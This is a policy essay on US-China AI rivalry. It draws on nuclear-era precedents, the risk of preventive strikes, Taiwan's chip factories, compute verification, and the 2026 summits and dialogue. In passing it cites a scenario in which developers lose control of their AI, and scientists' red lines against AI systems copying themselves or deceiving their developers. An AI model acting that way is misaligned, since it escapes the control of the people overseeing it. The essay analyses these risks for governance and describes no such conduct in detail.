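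The intelligence was poor throughout. CIA analysts expected no test before 1965 because they assumed that China would use plutonium. China instead used uranium from a plant that the analysts thought was behind schedule but that had been producing bomb-grade material since January. Robert Johnson's forecast that a nuclear China would stay cautious proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears.

American threats did little to slow China's nuclear programme and may have helped it along. Mao Zedong authorised the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait, and American nuclear deployments on Taiwan later in the decade strengthened his view that he had been right. He also wanted the prestige. When a senior official suggested in September 1964 that a speech should hint at preventive action, Robert Johnson objected that the hint would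 forewarn China and give it a justification for its bomb. Reassurance played no part in the outcome either. Washington held back because it thought it could tolerate a few Chinese bombs, and someone who expects AI to produce a decisive lead would be less willing to wait.

### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had fought the other country before, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had divergent foreign policy interests. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor that of international condemnation deterred them.

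This may not mean that deterrence would fail to protect data centres, because none of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both can. The data also mix actual attacks with ones that were only seriously considered, and far more can go wrong between considering an attack and carrying it out than a statistical model is likely to capture.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a later summary of their research, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) noted that most actual attacks came during wars already under way. They counted only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, both of which came after several wars. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought directly. Contrary to that forecast, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June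 2025, but Israel and Iran had exchanged missile strikes by then, so the attack still fit the pattern Fuhrmann and Kreps had found.

In all these recent cases, a stronger state was trying to stop a weaker one from catching up. If AI follows the same pattern, America is more likely to strike a Chinese AI project than the reverse, though most of the American debate is about the danger of a Chinese attack. An American strike also fits the record better because China's government is autocratic, the two countries fought each other in Korea, and their interests diverge.

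### A promise made from a lead

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. The original plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, would have put uranium mining and every dangerous facility under a United Nations authority. The plants would have been spread among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the offer, made the terms much tougher. Under his version, the Soviet Union would first submit to a survey of its resources, violators would face swift punishment that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage.

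Under the US plan for international control of atomic weapons, Washington could have collected the Soviet secrets and then walked away, having given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a "hidden U.S. veto" in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint, saying that the Soviets held just two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Moscow's counterproposal had the opposite fault, since it required America to destroy its bombs within three months and rely on each country to punish its own violators.

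A fairer sequence probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think Stalin was committed to building his own bomb from August 1945. Many American officials expected the US monopoly, which ended in 1949, to last for years, and they saw little reason to share it. Even with goodwill on both sides, any inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into one case, and Stalin's role in this one is a further reason for caution.

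Still, any AI deal would raise the problem of who goes first. If China opened its data centres to inspectors while America kept its best models and promised to restrain them later, America would learn how far China lagged and could leave the deal whenever it liked. Aschenbrenner's plan has the worst form of this problem. Each side would risk less if both took small steps at the same time.

### Arms control for something hard to count

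In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison drew a more hopeful lesson from the decades that followed. They pointed out that Washington and Moscow found common interests even while each was trying to get ahead. The two governments informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance. They also banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, later limited missile defences, and worked to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

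Kissinger and Allison thought America and China, as the only two AI superpowers, had a short time to do something similar. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to begin with a private conversation in which each described how he saw the risks and what he was doing about them. Formal negotiations and an international agency would come later. They had little hope for a pause or a ban, because no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

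The 1963 test ban seems the most useful precedent for a country with a lead. The US had many more warheads than the Soviet Union, but both sides stopped the same activity at the same time, and each could detect a violation from outside the other's territory. The ban didn't require either side to believe a promise about what the other would do after winning.

AI lacks most of these advantages, as Kissinger and Allison acknowledged. Inspectors can count warheads, but advances in AI happen in laboratories and in people's heads. Private companies lead the work, and they move too fast for treaties that take decades to negotiate. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. A technology with so many civilian uses would be hard to ban completely from military use, though governments might still restrict particular uses.

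A critic in The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* thought Beijing was unlikely to agree if Washington asked it to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while maintaining export controls that treat China as the country that must not get that AI. Amodei's plan faces the same objection.

### Would anyone start a war over AI?

RAND's main study of the question, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting, applies them to AGI, and works through three scenarios. It judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It also finds that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one, which agrees with the nuclear record. Because no war over AGI has ever happened, the study's ranking of the dangers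 rests on structured judgement, not on measured frequencies.

An attack makes sense only to a government that believes that AGI is coming soon and will be decisive, that force would stop the other side, that no less drastic measure would work, and that it could survive the response. Because a government would have to believe all of this at once, there is good reason to think an attack is unlikely.

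American signals most directly affect the first of these beliefs. RAND asked whether AI makes war more likely, and Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, answers "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter says people who work on AI policy face an uncomfortable choice, because explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could also tempt them to attack. An American president who boasts about winning also gives Beijing reason to believe that AI may become powerful.

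It isn't clear that Beijing is persuaded. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a larger share of influential people in China than in America doubt that current methods will scale to superintelligence. That scepticism lowers the risk of war for now. But the institute expects China to follow American projects closely, because American companies' security is too weak to keep Chinese spies out. If the doubters changed their minds, they might do so quickly, based on those companies' internal documents.

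### What an attack on Taiwan would do

China's most discussed option is an attack on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A blockade would stop new deliveries within weeks and could also stop production, since Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel. An invasion would probably do more lasting damage. Even if China captured a factory intact, it would need foreign parts, software and engineers to keep the factory running.

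If Taiwan's chip factories closed, American companies could still train models and automate research with the chips they already had. Parrack estimates that America has nine times China's AI compute, or nine units to China's one. If, purely for illustration, Nvidia's output in one year equals the whole American stock, then Huawei, which produces 4% as much as Nvidia, would add 0.36 units to China's stock in the first year. Even if Taiwan's factories never reopened, America added no compute, and Huawei doubled its output every year, China would need more than four years to catch up.

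So an attack on Taiwan would be a slow way for China to stop an American lead. It would come too late if AGI were a few months away, and there would be no hurry if AGI were decades away. An attack would help China only between those extremes, when chips made in the next few years would decide the outcome and Beijing knew it. China would also lose the Taiwanese chips that its companies smuggle in or rent abroad, and it would risk a war with the United States that could turn nuclear.

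Export controls that widen America's lead also weaken one of Beijing's reasons not to attack Taiwan, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China is allowed to buy, the less it loses if the island's chip factories are destroyed. This effect is probably small compared with the other losses China would suffer in a war, but it would grow if Washington tightened the controls while telling Beijing that the next few years would be decisive.

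China's other reasons for wanting Taiwan are much older than AI, so the AI motive is hard to isolate. The more likely danger may be that this motive pushes Beijing into a decision it was already close to making.

### Exercises and scenarios

RAND also runs exercises in which people respond to an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the "Day After AGI" series, in which participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate emergency for the United States and a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the national security adviser then leads them through what it means and how to prepare. These exercises can show which options an American team thinks of first and what information it wishes it had. They provide much less evidence about how Beijing would interpret an American signal, and the results depend on who wrote the scenario and who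 takes part.

Written scenarios offer more detail, but their authors decide how everyone behaves. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In one of its two endings, American developers keep racing because China is close behind, and they lose control of their AI. In the other, they slow down long enough to build a system they can control, and they still finish ahead. The good ending therefore depends on a lead large enough to let them slow down without being overtaken, much as Amodei's argument does.

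In AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, the deal comes earlier. The American and Chinese governments act together before either has won, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list. The same essay credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. That is a good reason to take the group's views on future AI capabilities seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the group can predict what governments will do. *AI 2040* cannot show that Beijing would sign such a deal, because the group itself decided how Beijing acts in the scenario.

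A month later some of the same people changed the order. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, say it may be better to start with American rules and then extend them abroad. They argue that slowing American companies would slow China as well, by leaving it with weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. Their options run roughly from the crudest to the most ambitious:

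- a temporary pause, enforced for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers
- a rule that, say, 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to safety research whose code and outputs the company publishes, which would leave 5% for everything else
- a ban on using any model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended
- a limit on total risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors

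The last option looks hard to defend at a risk of 1% a month, which compounds to about 11% a year, and nobody can yet measure the risk that precisely. The compute shares are cruder but much easier to check. Beijing might also learn something from them, because an American company that accepted auditors and gave up most of its research compute would be making a real sacrifice. But Chinese officials could also read in the plan that it is expected to slow China.

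### How either side would check

A deal between the two governments would need similar checks, run by people who do not trust each other. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, which inspectors can count, even though Kissinger and Allison were right that nobody can count ideas.

Few plants in the world can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, register who bought it, and visit data centres to confirm that it was where the owner said. A register started today would be missing an unknown number of chips, because smugglers have already moved some and China makes others in its own plants.

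Inspectors would then need to find out what the declared chips were doing. A treaty might cap the computation used in any one training run. Inspectors could compare a company's logs with its electricity use, or rerun a sample of the work on a machine they trusted and check whether the results matched. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that such simple methods would already make a large unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide, especially if inspectors worked beside the staff and could question them. That is plausible for a declared site, but inspectors with enough access to verify compliance may also be able to steal secrets, the same problem that Zaidi and Dafoe found in the 1946 case.

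Monitoring power use would help to find undeclared sites. A hundred thousand chips drawing 1.5 kilowatts each need 150 megawatts, and a load that size shows up on a power grid and in cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Inspectors could also restrict the fast connections between groups of chips, because chips that train a model together usually have to exchange data constantly. The chips could still serve customers but would be poorly suited to a large joint training run. This restriction is less secure than it used to be, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses much of its compute to generate answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

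Satellites can find a data centre without revealing what it is training. Similarly, in 1964 they showed the CIA China's nuclear test site but not what fuel the bomb would use.

Algorithmic progress is an even harder problem. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after three years developers could stay within a fixed cap on computation and still build a model that would take 27 times that much computation today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research, which uses fewer chips and is harder to monitor. No two rival powers have tried any of these methods on each other's AI programmes.

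A deal could withstand more cheating if it let both countries keep more chips. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would add little to what its owner already had if both countries openly ran millions, but it could be the most powerful in the world if they had dismantled nearly all of them.

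## What the two governments have done and what surveys find

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips, because staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough. Three weeks later the administration stopped exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. Officials said the rules were aimed at China's armed forces and later described the policy as "a small yard and a high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. But Sullivan had set no limit on the lead America should seek, and Beijing called the policy containment.

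China complained to the World Trade Organization, restricted purchases from the American chipmaker Micron, and began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2023 Washington tightened its export rules to cover the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. About two weeks later China attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and joined the United States and more than two dozen other governments in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The new controls did not keep China away from the summit, but the warning did not commit any government to act.

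The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with Tarun Chhabra helping to lead the American side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides held no second round while Biden was in office. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It required little change from the US, since American nuclear policy already called for a human in the loop, and it included no inspections.

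### Trump's first year back

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The next month, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, with an introduction by Trump that called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

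Trump's chip policy was much less consistent than his language. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for China. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it agreed to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is much more powerful, in return for 25% of the revenue.

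The H200 was still the best AI chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders because China was building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the sales were meant as reassurance, they did very little to reassure China. Chinese buyers had watched Washington ban, allow and tax the same chip within five months, so they had good reason to look for another supplier, whatever they thought of American intentions.

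### How American elites changed their minds

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. DeepSeek made the argument for racing much stronger, but the shift had already begun in 2024, when Altman published an essay on democratic and authoritarian AI and the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project.

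With the calls for pacing in September 2026, company heads moved back towards their 2023 position, but the government did not. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) lists the official responses. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that the companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted laboratories to be held responsible for what they built, but thought it important to stay ahead. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called fears of AI a hoax. Beijing had heard roughly the same message from American companies and officials in 2023, but by 2026 it was hearing different messages from them.

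### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May that their governments would hold talks on AI. A few days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed the agreement and called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to work together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

In September, Bessent spent the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington negotiating a channel for AI emergencies. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as part of the consultations on trade. That Tuesday, Trump told the United Nations that America would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it. On Thursday, hours before he met Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. According to China's account of the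 meeting, Xi said the two sides should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and Trump said they should strengthen cooperation on AI.

Each government then published its own version of the deal. The two versions, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. The two countries would set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November (or "by" November, in the American text), and create a channel for incidents. The main difference is the name, which is "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the White House version and "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, though the Chinese text did not use it. The disagreement is trivial,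 but it is a reason to check any American account of what Xi has agreed to.

Neither government explained what would count as an incident, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover the AI-enabled attacks that Kyle Chan had in mind when he proposed a hotline. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

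In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he wanted from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This is close to what the Carnegie and Brookings scholars had proposed. He added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

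Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls with a rule covering chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The meeting was still friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and an airport welcome that Xi had never before given a foreign leader. Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". This promise is flawed as reassurance because it seems to end with Trump's term in January 2029.

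### Did they agree on military AI?

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said in the same interview that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and, more narrowly, that AI must not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own targets would break the broader rule but might well satisfy the narrower one. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

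China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI but says the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China had used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so the wording is poor evidence of a new agreement. The Chinese account is firmer on Taiwan. It reports that Xi told the American side to "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to the relationship, and that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan independence.

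The two leaders may well have discussed military AI and agreed in general terms, since Xi has no obvious reason to object to the principle. But both governments put the 2024 nuclear commitment in writing, while the specific claim here comes from one American official on television. Until Beijing confirms that claim, I would treat it as weaker than the 2024 statement, even though it covers far more weapons.

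### Whether the dialogue has met

Neither government appears to have announced a working session of the AI dialogue by early December. On trade, by contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would follow. The September texts refer to the "next" AI exchange, so the two sides probably count the talks before Xi's visit as the first, and they may count the conversations in Shenzhen as the second. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for a public event on 23 November, still treated the next steps as an open question.

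China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that specialists at a Brookings event in October set modest goals for the November talks. They hoped for a regular structure for the dialogue and some way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Kyle Chan thought both were feasible and stressed that approval from China's top leaders matters even if the first talks have little substance. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate over.

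Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known business is mostly trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and what happens when their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Bessent said he was approaching the talks with "a very realistic point of view". Neither side has published an AI agenda for the meeting.

### What people in China make of it

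Chinese officials reject American talk of an AI race and American proposals for a slowdown in similar terms, but they welcome dialogue. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that in mid-September Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI down. Guo dismissed the slowdown proposals as fearmongering. Two weeks later, after the Washington summit, China called dialogue with America an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing seems to object to a slowdown designed in America but remain open to talks about risk.

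State media go further. Qi's article in the Communist Party-owned Global Times argues that Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal to do so are both meant to contain China. It correctly points out that Amodei wanted tighter chip controls in the same essay. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the paper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no American company would really do it. The best answer to Ma would be for an American company to slow down. Zhou Mi, from a research academy under China's commerce ministry, said that Americans expect others to do to them what they would do to others. The Global Times chooses experts who share its editorial line, so their agreement is weak evidence.

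Chinese scholars sound calmer. A commentary on the May summit from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The university's governance centre also says that the rivalry over chips, frontier models and computing infrastructure has not eased, but that both governments still see practical value in communicating. Chinese universities answer to the state, so these views are not fully independent. Private meetings may be more informative. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who takes part in them, told NPR that his Chinese counterparts see their country as an underdog and are saying for the first time that AI is too important not to discuss, even without parity. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, heard "a sense of shared vulnerability". Both are Americans describing what Chinese participants told them, and people who attend such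 meetings probably favour dialogue more than their colleagues do.

None of these groups treats American talk of winning as a bluff, and none of them treats the slowdown proposals as reassurance.

### What the unofficial talks produced

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. Participants first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its own developers. In Venice in September 2024, they called for agreements between governments on preparing for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers for proof that their systems would stay under human control.

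The 2026 incident channel may not have come from the Venice proposal, though it resembles a small part of it. Emergency hotlines are an old idea in diplomacy, Brookings scholars were also proposing one, and neither government credited the scientists when it announced the channel. Xi's phrase about human control cannot have come from these dialogues, because the Chinese government published it shortly before their first meeting.

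The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a narrower dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, a participant for seven years, discusses it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The dialogue's most tangible public product is a joint glossary of AI terms, which is useful because negotiators who define "autonomous" differently can sign the same sentence without agreeing on what it means.

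This kind of talk is more likely to have contributed to an official result. Shanahan says the 2024 nuclear statement was possible only because of years of quiet Track II discussion of the topic. But he was speaking of such talks in general, he took part in them, and a government with nuclear weapons has its own reasons to keep a human in charge of those weapons. His account is therefore good evidence that the talks helped prepare the statement, but weaker evidence that they were necessary.

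The clearest case of Track II influence concerns military contacts, not AI. Sarah Beran, who ran China policy on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that after China cut off military contacts in 2022, her team used Track II meetings to try out ideas for restoring them. The team then negotiated the same ideas through official channels, and Biden and Xi restored the contacts in 2023. No comparable first-hand account exists yet for the incident channel.

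### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls find that most Americans prefer safety to speed, by a margin that changes a lot with the wording.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to lead in AI, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. They asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question did not mention China. Most respondents also thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a politician could cite the survey in favour of either policy.

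In a June 2024 poll of American voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording favored caution by describing it as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. On another question, only 23% wanted America to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage, while 50% wanted it to use its lead to stop any country from building such a system, through safety restrictions and strict testing.

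| Poll | Choice offered | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Safety rules or faster development | 80% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Careful approach or being the first country | 75% in each party | not comparable |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Restrain every country or outpace China | 50% | 23% |

When the question names China, more people still choose the cautious option than the alternative, but its support falls sharply and many more people choose neither. Even the cautious option in that question has America using its lead to restrain everyone else, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing. The results suggest that a president could slow AI down without angering most voters, at least before the events of 2026. They provide very little evidence about whether voters would support reassurance, because none of the questions covers whether Washington should promise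 not to use AI to dominate China, or accept limits on itself in return for Chinese limits.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the rhetoric

Biden spoke more softly about AI than Trump, and got one round of talks with China and a sentence about nuclear weapons. Trump promised dominance and got a dialogue and an emergency channel. Tough talk may not be why Trump got more, because he also let China buy better chips than Biden had, met Xi three times in seven months, and governed when models were far more capable and therefore more alarming.

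The summits show the same problem at closer range.

| Summit in 2026 | American signals on AI | What else was happening | China's response on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | White House memo accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI | Sanctions on Chinese firms over Iran; Xi warned that Taiwan could lead to conflict | Agreed to hold government talks |
| September, Washington | Threats of sanctions over distillation; offer of an incident channel | Taiwan arms sale on hold; Board of Trade began work | Agreed to the dialogue and the channel |
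| November, Shenzhen | Tighter limits on rented chips; offer to share testing methods | Tariff cuts unfinished; truce close to expiry | Called for coordination on AI safety |

Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists the accusations and sanctions that preceded the May visit, and The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026) reports Xi's warning. Taiwan may matter most. Trump called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip", and in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). If Xi agreed to the AI channel partly to keep that package on hold, his agreement is weak evidence of how he interprets American statements on AI.

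Talk of winning does not make every agreement impossible. Trump rejected global controls on AI at the United Nations on a Tuesday, and by that weekend China had agreed to the dialogue and the channel. But a hotline requires few concessions, and a government that feared American domination would want one at least as much as a government that did not. The more dangerous effects of race talk would show up where outsiders cannot see them, such as in a secret laboratory's budget, the targets that Chinese spies choose, or what Xi's advisers tell him a decisive American lead would mean for the party. Chinese leaders might also exaggerate their fears in public to get chip controls lifted, or hide them to avoid looking weak.
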